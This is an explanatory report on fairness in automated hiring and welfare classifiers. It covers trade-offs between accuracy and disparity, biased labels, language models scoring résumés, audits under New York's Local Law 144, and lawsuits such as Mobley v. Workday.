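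Exact equality lowers accuracy because the classifier can do no better for any group than for the one it predicts worst, and it may have to make some decisions at random to make the groups equal. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points made this randomness unnecessary.

Title VII forbids separate cut-offs for employment tests, so American employers should expect equalising error rates to reduce accuracy by at least as much as these results show. The study also covers only data in tables, such as age, schooling and occupation, not free text or images.

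### How much depends on the data

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 data sets, the largest collection so far, and tested seven methods on 136 combinations of data and protected traits. Many of the corrections had almost no effect, changing accuracy and disparity by no more than 0.01. Where disparity did fall noticeably, accuracy often fell too. The ranking of the methods changed from one data set to the next, and "learning fair representations", which often ranked highly, sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

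Simson and colleagues then tried to use the features of a data set to predict how well each method would work. The predictions for all seven methods depended on how easily the other columns reveal the protected trait. The gap in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. An employer therefore can't learn much about its own case from a method's average score and has to test several methods on its own records.

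The averages can also mislead because they mix large gaps with tiny ones. Xiao and colleagues report that the second version of their method, which changes some people's recorded group before training, cut the gap in selection rates by 47% on average. In absolute terms, the average reduction was about five percentage points. Four of their results show the range:

| Data and model | Gap in selection rates (points) | True positive rate, worse-off group | Accuracy |
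|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex, logistic regression | 17 → 6 | 18% → 36% | 82% → 81% |
| High income, by sex, random forest | 18 → 7 | 33% → 47% | 84% → 83% |
| COMPAS, by race, neural network | 18 → 6 | 72% → 73% | 68% → 67% |
| Use of health care, by sex, logistic regression | 6 → 3 | 26% → 31% | 86% → 86% |

In the first row, the model finds twice as many of the women with high incomes and loses only one point of accuracy. But high accuracy is easy to reach on the census data, because most people in it do not have high incomes. A model that predicted "low income" for everybody would be right about 76% of the time, so an employer should also check precision.

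Xiao and colleagues also tested how correcting for one trait affects the gap in selection rates by another. When Fair-SMOTE, which adds invented records to balance the data, corrected for one trait, such as sex, the gap by the other, such as race, roughly doubled on average. Their own method left the second gap almost unchanged. A developer who measures only the corrected trait would miss this side effect.

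### Who gains and who loses

A smaller gap can mean that the worse-off group does better, that the better-off group does worse, or both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, separated these effects for eight methods and 32 tasks with one protected trait. Averaged over the tasks, five of the results were:

| Method | Selection rate, better-off group | Selection rate, worse-off group | Ratio of the averages | True positive rates, better-off and worse-off |
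|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.9% | 34.8% | 0.71 | 70.4%, 60.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 0.77 | 65.4%, 64.9% |
| Equalised odds after training | 46.5% | 39.2% | 0.84 | 66.0%, 63.1% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 46.2% | 39.7% | 0.86 | 66.9%, 68.7% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 0.86 | 64.6%, 66.1% |

(Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first whenever the second succeeds.)

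Across all eight methods, the worse-off group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of tests and fell in 3%, while the better-off group's fell in 52% and rose in 7%. The 2025 paper calls this a zero-sum pattern, which is a little too strong, since Fair-SMOTE raised the worse-off group's rate by almost five points and lowered the other group's by fewer than three. But if an employer has a fixed number of places, every place one group gains must come from another group.

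The same paper tested a way to avoid this by correcting only the decisions about the worse-off group. Compared with correcting both groups, accuracy was about the same in 28 of the 32 tasks, better in two and worse in two. Nobody in the better-off group did worse as a result, but a larger gap between the groups remained and more people were selected. The overall selection rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than with no correction, compared with 2.3 points higher when both groups were corrected. Chen and colleagues describe the extra point as marginal, but for an employer that invites 315 of 1,000 applicants, the full 3.3 points means 33 more interviews, an increase of about a tenth. Changing decisions for only one group would also be very hard to defend under American employment law.

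Levelling down is a worse outcome, in which the gap closes because the model gets worse for everybody and worst for the group that was ahead. Earlier work found this with images and text. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, looked for it in 13 methods on seven image data sets, including photographs of faces and of skin lesions. Their results on test data cover 90 combinations:

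| Compared with ordinary training | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Model more accurate for both groups | 29 |
| Better for the group that was behind, worse for the other | 9 |
| Worse for both groups | 39 |
| Worse for the group that was behind, better for the other | 13 |

A model can fall in one of these rows because of a difference of a fraction of a point, so the 39 cases include some trivial losses, but others were large. On a set of celebrity photographs, one method raised the demographic parity score from 67 to 93 out of 100 but lowered accuracy from 87% to 80%. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and has nothing to do with fairness, was the only method that helped both groups on all seven data sets.

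Tan and colleagues conclude that most fairness methods do not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. For their ordinary model, they trained many versions and kept the one that came closest to the best result seen for each group. They were therefore searching for a less discriminatory model without changing the training objective, and this worked about as well as most of the specialised methods. This helps American employers, because choosing between finished models carries less legal risk than training under a constraint.

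It is unclear why tables and images differ. Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, so a gap can look closed in training and reopen on new people. Their own models made errors on about 9% of their training data and behaved similarly on the test data. An employer that screens video interviews or free text therefore has more reason to worry about levelling down than one that uses a small model on a table of qualifications. Either employer can detect levelling down by reporting each group's selection rate and true positive rate before and after the correction, as well as the gaps between groups.

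### What makes a correction cheap or expensive

When the labels are right, the gap in base rates largely determines how much accuracy is lost by equalizing selection rates. In the running example, a perfect classifier with 420 places would select exactly the qualified people, with an impact ratio of 0.60. To reach 0.80 with the same number of places, the employer would have to move 27 places from A to B. Each move replaces a qualified person with an unqualified one, which makes two errors, so accuracy falls by 5.4 points.

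The same target reduces accuracy much less for the employer's real classifier, which is far from perfect. Moving 20 of its 315 places from A to B, as in the earlier illustration, loses 14 qualified people from A and gains 11 from B. This adds only six errors among 1,000 applicants, or 0.6 points, because a mediocre model distinguishes poorly between applicants near the cut-off. Parity may therefore reduce accuracy more as prediction improves, so small losses in experiments with crude models are weak evidence about what a much better model would lose.

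Satisfying equalised odds or equal opportunity can require a smaller loss of accuracy as prediction improves, since a perfect classifier satisfies both. In the census data that many of these studies use, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A model can equalise true positive rates on this data with little loss of accuracy, but to reach an impact ratio of 0.8, its predictions must differ greatly from the labels.

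The effect of limited capacity is harder to predict. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that their corrections reduced accuracy so little partly because each programme could help so few people. When the cut-off is high, people in real need are common on both sides of it, so a small shift can close the gap. They expected larger losses in programmes with more places. But when they varied the number of places in the Kansas project, precision was about the same with the correction as without it at every size, so the results do not confirm their explanation.

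A high cut-off often lowers the original impact ratio, so a selective employer may also have to reassign a larger share of its places to reach 0.80, even if each reassignment reduces accuracy only slightly.

Finally, a model may predict less accurately for one group, perhaps because the records describe its members poorly. The cut-off then has to move further to select the same share of the group's qualified members, which also selects more unqualified ones. Rodolfa and colleagues give this as the other likely reason for large losses of accuracy. In this case, better features or more data would reduce both the disparity and the loss of accuracy.

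### When the labels are wrong

All of these losses in accuracy were calculated as if the labels were correct. If biased managers recorded some qualified members of B as unqualified, a correction will appear to reduce accuracy more than it does. Suppose, as before, that 200 members of B are qualified but the records show only 120. Of the 280 recorded as unqualified, 80 (29%) are actually qualified. The employer moves 20 places to B and, according to the records, gains 11 qualified people and nine unqualified ones. If 29% of those nine are actually qualified, the true gain is between 13 and 14 qualified people, compared with 14 lost from A. The same 20 moves then produce a net loss of less than one qualified person, rather than the three shown in the records.

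Michael Wick, Swetasudha Panda and Jean-Baptiste Tristan made this argument in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They added bias to simulated data whose true labels they knew. Fairness and accuracy conflicted in the usual way when they measured accuracy against the biased labels, but fairer models could also be more accurate when they used the true labels. The result depends on the assumption that Yeom and Tschantz call "We're All Equal", and an employer needs independent evidence for it, such as the later performance of people the old managers would have rejected.

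The best-known real example is a commercial score that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care, studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019). Its developer had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money is spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the score underrated black patients' need. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

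Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same records with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This increase required no fairness constraint or separate cut-offs. The new model is worse at predicting bills but better at predicting illness, and the programme was meant for ill people. Few corrections in the comparative studies have nearly as large an effect, which is a strong reason to examine the label before trying any of them.

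### Hiring tests and language models

Industrial psychologists have studied the same trade-off for decades as the validity–diversity dilemma, where validity is the correlation between test scores and job performance. They long thought that tests of general mental ability were the most valid common method, and these tests also produce some of the largest racial gaps in scores. An employer that wanted a more diverse workforce apparently had to accept worse predictions.

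In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected for researchers being able to observe only the people an employer hired. Their revision lowered the estimated validity of ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31, below the 0.42 for structured interviews. White applicants score higher than black applicants on average, by about 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. If an employer selects 30% of white applicants and scores follow a bell curve, these differences imply impact ratios of about 0.31 for the test and 0.75 for the interview. On these figures, the interview predicts performance better and has a smaller disparity.

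Using both still predicts a little better than the interview alone. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.2, the best combination raises validity from 0.42 to 0.48 but lowers the impact ratio to 0.46. The employer has to decide whether the gain in validity justifies the lower ratio. This decision gets easier when more methods are available. Christopher Berry, Filip Lievens and colleagues (2024) found that leaving ability tests out of a broader set of methods generally had little effect on validity and substantially reduced adverse impact. These are averages over many jobs, and ability tests may be more useful in some of them. But the approach suits American law well, because the employer chooses its methods before anyone applies. A developer can choose a classifier's features in the same way, by comparing how much each one improves prediction with how much it increases the disparity.

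A different problem with language models is that they can treat applicants with identical qualifications differently. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave several models résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or sex. The models showed little bias when given a simple prompt and told not to discriminate. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, and anti-bias instructions no longer solved the problem. The models favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men.

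Karvonen and Marks then located the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to race or sex in models whose inner workings they could access, and neutralised it while the model read each résumé. The differences fell below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%, with little loss of general ability. One would expect the loss to be small, because the résumés were otherwise the same and ignoring who had sent them removed no information relevant to the job. The method does not address real differences in applicants' schooling or experience, which can still produce a low impact ratio. It also requires access to a model's inner workings, which most employers do not have for the models they rent. Newer models may behave differently, but reassuring results did not hold up under a more realistic prompt, which is a reason to test with the employer's actual instructions.

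### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam provides a rare test of whether a correction still works outside the laboratory. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look for errors or fraud. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. The city took unusual care to choose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and it used 15 features that excluded sex, age, nationality and obvious proxies such as postcodes.

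The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The city reweighted the training data, and the disparity largely disappeared in its tests. When it tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often instead. It also wrongly flagged women more often than men, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

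Several things could have caused this. Reweighing balances the training data but guarantees nothing about new applicants. The training records also covered people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, who may have differed from applicants in general. The result could also be due to chance. If a city compares two groups of 200 innocent applicants and wrongly flags about 30% of each, the measured gap has a margin of error of plus or minus nine percentage points. When a few thousand records are divided by nationality, sex and outcome, it is hard to tell a successful correction from a lucky one. The gap between men and women may also have been a side effect of correcting for background, like those Xiao and colleagues measured with Fair-SMOTE.

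Rodolfa and colleagues' corrections held up on later data, but those data were historical, and the researchers had more data than Amsterdam did. A four-month field trial confirmed their housing model's predictions, but they report no such trial of the fairness correction. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check in November 2023, so nobody knows whether a second correction would have lasted longer than the first.

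## Auditing a classifier in use

Amsterdam discovered that its correction had failed because it kept measuring once the model began to process real applications. Employers need to do the same, since applicant pools change, vendors update their models, and recruiters may not use scores as the developer intended. An audit of a classifier in use has six steps:

1. Define the decision and the population, such as "invited to interview, among everyone who applied for warehouse jobs this year".
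2. Establish which group each person belongs to, by asking them or by estimating it.
3. Compute the selection rates and impact ratios, with their margins of error.
4. Trace any disparity to its cause.
5. Test whether another model or cut-off would serve the employer as well with a smaller disparity.
6. Report the results, including who is missing from the data, and repeat the audit when the model or the applicant pool changes.

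In the running example, the classifier selects 225 of 600 people from A and 90 of 400 from B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.60. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.74, so the auditor can be fairly sure the true ratio is below four fifths. The auditor can trace the cause by calculating the ratio after each stage of the hiring process, then rerunning the classifier with one feature at a time set to the same value for everyone. If the ratio rises to 0.75 when everyone has the same commuting distance, that feature accounts for much of the gap, and the employer has to justify it or drop it. If no single feature matters much, the auditor should examine combinations of features and the labels.

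### Missing and inferred group membership

Auditors often don't know applicants' race or sex. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 hiring-tool audits published under a New York City law and found that 83% lacked this information for some applicants. In some audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those without.

To show how much missing data can matter, Gerchick and colleagues assume that everyone with missing data belongs to a single group. Suppose 100 more people applied in the running example without stating their group, and all of them were members of B. B's selection rate could be anywhere from 90/500 = 18%, if none of them were selected, to 190/500 = 38%, if all were. Since A's rate is 37.5%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.48 to 1.01. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Under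 the more realistic assumption that people with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure falls to 28%.

An auditor with access to the employer's records can narrow the range, because the records show which of those 100 people were selected. If 30 were selected, the ratio must lie between 0.47 and 0.83, no matter how the 100 divide between A and B.

Auditors can instead infer group membership. A common American method combines surname and address. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are black and 40% are white, and a black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability that the applicant is black is then (0.6 × 2)/(0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 75%. Auditors often assign each person to the most probable group, which inevitably puts some people in the wrong one.

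These errors change the impact ratio even when the classifier's decisions stay the same:

| Errors in the inferred groups | Selection rate, labelled A | Selection rate, labelled B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 22.5% | 0.60 |
| 20% of each group mislabelled at random | 35.4% | 26.6% | 0.75 |
| 30% of each group mislabelled at random | 34.2% | 28.4% | 0.83 |
| 80 members of B labelled A, 36 of them selected | 38.4% | 16.9% | 0.44 |

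In the second row, the auditor wrongly labels 120 members of A, 45 of whom the classifier selected, and 80 members of B, 18 of whom it selected. The group labelled B therefore contains 320 members of B and 120 members of A, and the classifier selected 72 + 45 = 117 of these 440 people. Random labelling errors mix the groups and bring their measured selection rates closer together, so a classifier that clearly fails the four-fifths rule can appear to pass it.

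Errors that aren't random can instead make the disparity look worse than it is. In the last row, the method misses members of B who live in mostly A neighbourhoods, and the classifier happens to select many of them. The remaining people labelled B then have an unusually low selection rate.

An auditor can correct for random errors by asking a random sample of applicants for their group. In the second row, the sample would show that about 85.7% of people labelled A belong to A, and 72.7% of people labelled B belong to B. If *a* and *b* are the true selection rates, then

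0.857*a* + 0.143*b* = 35.4%

0.273*a* + 0.727*b* = 26.6%

and solving these gives the original 37.5% and 22.5%. The correction fails if mislabelled people are selected more or less often than other members of their own group, so the auditor should check this in the sample too.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Those 116 audits were done under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the law made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

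The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Federal agencies do not expect the combinations. If the tool selects people, the auditor uses selection rates. If it only scores them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. It does not cover age or disability, and it does not require a check of whether the tool predicts job performance. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, treats that as the central question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She considers disparate impact law one of the few legal incentives to check that AI screeners work as advertised. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Cen and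 Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors may also exclude certain historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice.

The law's largest gap is its scope. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same model can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

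Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool was out of scope. They call this situation "null compliance". Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, since a ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the fines.

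In the 13 distinct employer-posted reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of a larger set of audits. These findings are compatible, because a report with 30 ratios has about a 70% chance of containing at least one low ratio if each has an independent 4% chance of being low. Many of the low ratios may come from small groups, and the law does not require a significance test, which would help readers judge whether a low ratio could be due to chance.

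The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement.

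### pymetrics and the same number as target and test

The best-documented audit of a hiring vendor came before the New York law. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes this audit of pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games. Pymetrics used the four-fifths rule as a target when it built its models. The auditors, from Northeastern University, checked whether the company's code and procedures enforced this target and concluded that they did. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there.

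According to Bommasani and colleagues, the auditors confirmed that the seven models they inspected were trained under a constraint to avoid adverse impact. This is useful evidence because companies do not always do what they advertise. But an audit that tests for the target used in training mostly shows that the software works as designed, not that the games measure anything the job requires or that the ratio will hold for later applicants.

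Bommasani and colleagues examined results job by job and found adverse impact in many jobs, even though pymetrics had tested its model. Pymetrics supplied the data for the study but could not veto it. About a quarter of all applications from black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. If pymetrics had recommended black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have gone forward. The study does not establish the cause, but one plausible reason is that the applicants for a particular job differ from the people on whom the company tested its model.

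An auditor who looks at one employer at a time can also miss harm that builds up across employers. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received no recommendation for any of them, a higher share than expected by chance. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other as long as the applicant's game results stayed on file.

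### Ways to pass without being fair

Pooling data can hide a disparity, as it did in pymetrics's own figures. Local Law 144 lets auditors combine data from several employers and different kinds of job. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer, if any. The reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted for tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same analyses.

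The law also allows invented "test data" when there is too little real data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same selection rate, regardless of the rates the tool produces for real applicants.

Auditing at a convenient cut-off can also hide a disparity. Suppose two groups are the same size, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If the cut-off is the median of all the scores, 55% of the higher-scoring group and 45% of the other pass, a ratio of 0.82. If an employer interviews only the top 10%, the rates are 12.2% and 7.8%, a ratio of 0.64. An auditor who follows New York's rule for scoring tools would publish the 0.82, because the rule compares pass rates at the median.

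Finally, an audit that tests only the tool can miss how people use it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with or without help from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard against a biased tool, and reviewers in a real company may also add their own biases.

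Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a whole hiring process instead. Barcelona's public employment service uses a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. An analyst chooses the search terms and filters, reviews the profiles the platform returns, and draws up a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked worse:

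| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |

People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were absent from the data. Galdón-Clavell cannot say whether the service excluded them or someone removed their records.

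The audit could not establish the cause of these gaps. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or work experience, so some of the difference might have a legitimate explanation. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so, and the vendor did not disclose how it matched candidates. An employer that wants to audit its hiring should therefore store every search, filter and shortlist from the start, and require access to the vendor's test results in the contract.

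The Barcelona figures also show why audits need repeating. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented change to the model, so a single audit would have found a large or a small gap depending on the year. Shortlisting rates roughly halved over the same period, which by itself would have cut the gap to about 3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved as well. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but the employers that use these systems hold much of the necessary data.

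### The Meta settlement

A settlement can avoid some of these problems by setting targets for what a system does in use. In June 2022 the US Justice Department settled a case against Meta over housing advertisements on Facebook. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that Meta had to stop using traits such as race and sex in its targeting, develop a non-discriminatory alternative, and pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

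The alternative was a program that compares the mix of people eligible to see an ad with the mix of people who actually see it, and adjusts delivery while the ad is running. The variance between them is roughly the share of views that would have to go to other groups for the two mixes to match. Meta agreed to meet targets covering the vast majority of housing ads by the end of 2023. The variance would be at most 10% for sex on 91.7% of those ads, and at most 10% for estimated race or ethnicity on 81.0% of them. An outside firm, Guidehouse, was to verify the figures, and a court kept oversight until June 2026.

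These targets are precise, but they allow disparities that would fail the four-fifths rule. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience and an ad's views go 60% to men and 40% to women, the variance is 10% and the ad meets the limit, even though women are only 0.67 times as likely as men to see it. Small groups have even less protection. If a group makes up 12% of the audience and receives 2% of the views, the variance can still be 10%. The figures for race also depend on inferences about people's race.

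In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen and colleagues tested the program from outside Meta. They found that it reduced variance but also raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so the same budget showed the ad to fewer people. The settlement's targets are based on views instead of people, and Meta is allowed to narrow a gap by showing an ad less to the favoured group. Meta could therefore meet the targets without showing housing ads to any more people from the disadvantaged group.

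### Auditing single decisions

A simple experiment can sometimes show whether software treated a rejected applicant differently, which selection rates cannot show. The EEOC alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. According to the EEOC's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and received an interview offer.

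*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* automates this comparison. The auditor lists the protected traits and their close proxies, sets them to the values of the most favoured group, and scores the applicant again:

shift = original score − new score

Suppose the cut-off is 60. An applicant who scores 57, and 62 after the change, has a shift of −5, and the auditor flags the decision because the applicant would have passed. Someone who goes from 40 to 47 has a larger shift, but the software would have rejected them either way. If time for human review is limited, the auditor can send reviewers the flagged cases with the largest shifts. In a test on census data, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people the model had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group.

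Those results depend on the method's own definition of harm, which counts a person as harmed only if the decision changes when the auditor changes the listed features. The method would have missed the discrimination at Duke Power, because changing a black worker's recorded race while leaving the lack of a diploma unchanged would not have changed the decision. The test is therefore closer to one for disparate treatment than to one for disparate impact. The paper also reports that correcting all the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but did not bring it to 0.8, because features that the auditor had classed as merit also correlated with the protected traits.

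### Auditing language models that screen CVs

Researchers run the same kind of experiment on language models by giving them CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave black men lower ones. At a given cut-off, these differences could change the probability of being hired by about one to three percentage points, which matters most when an employer hires only a few per cent of applicants.

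In *Auditing Large Language Models for Race & Gender Disparities*, Johann Gaebler, Sharad Goel and colleagues (2025) applied the method to real applications for teaching jobs in an American school district. They found moderate disparities by race and sex, which changed little when they reworded the instructions or varied the documents the model received. Karvonen and Marks's results, by contrast, depended heavily on the prompt, and the models they tested favoured black applicants. The direction of the bias evidently varies between models and settings, so an employer can't assume it knows which group a model will disadvantage.

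Vendors have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so an employer should run the experiment on its current model. It should also submit each CV several times unchanged, because a language model may give the same CV different scores. The auditor needs to know how much of a gap is noise. The experiment detects only unequal treatment of identical CVs, so the employer must also measure selection rates among real applicants.

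### What legal investigators need

Plaintiffs and regulators usually have to start without any of this data. Chien and colleagues studied 15 American legal actions over algorithms, including lawsuits, settlements and complaints to regulators. They identified five problems on which research could help more:

- finding a model that is equally accurate and less discriminatory
- following bias through several connected algorithms
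- measuring a disparate impact in a way that fits the law
- working with little access to the model and its data
- dealing with missing information about group membership

Academic work on fairness metrics mostly assumes that the researcher has the model, the labels and each person's demographic group. In a suit against the insurer State Farm, black homeowners alleged that its software subjected their claims to extra scrutiny. The plaintiffs had none of the company's data, so they relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders. The alleged harm was delay and more paperwork, which a standard selection rate does not measure.

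Chien and colleagues criticise computer scientists for overusing the four-fifths rule, but they wrongly claim that the Supreme Court endorsed it in *Griggs*.

### Mobley v. Workday

A major pending case on hiring software is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He said employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

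Title VII and similar statutes mainly regulate employers, and Workday was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin still let the case against Workday continue, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. In 2025 she preliminarily certified a nationwide group of older applicants, which lets them join an age discrimination claim.

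On 22 June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. One alleges that the software violates federal disability law by using signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect applicants from other states who sought jobs outside California. The judge held that the law could apply because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she had called the argument "odd", since it seemed to expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

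No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. At this stage the judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software, but that figure does not show how many were rejected because of an algorithm's score.

If the agency theory survives, a rejected applicant could sue one vendor instead of a hundred employers, and could seek access to the model and the vendor's own tests. Employers would remain liable too, so a contract that calls a tool "bias-free" would not protect them. The court may have to decide whether to measure disparity across all of Workday's customers or for each job. Pooling could hide disparities at individual employers, as it did with pymetrics, but separate measurements would make it harder to argue that one system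 harmed everyone in the same way. Workday could reply that its customers choose the requirements and cut-offs. That defence would be stronger where an employer had changed the settings than where it had accepted the vendor's recommendations.

An audit under Local Law 144 would be little help with the age and disability claims, because the law requires no figures on either.
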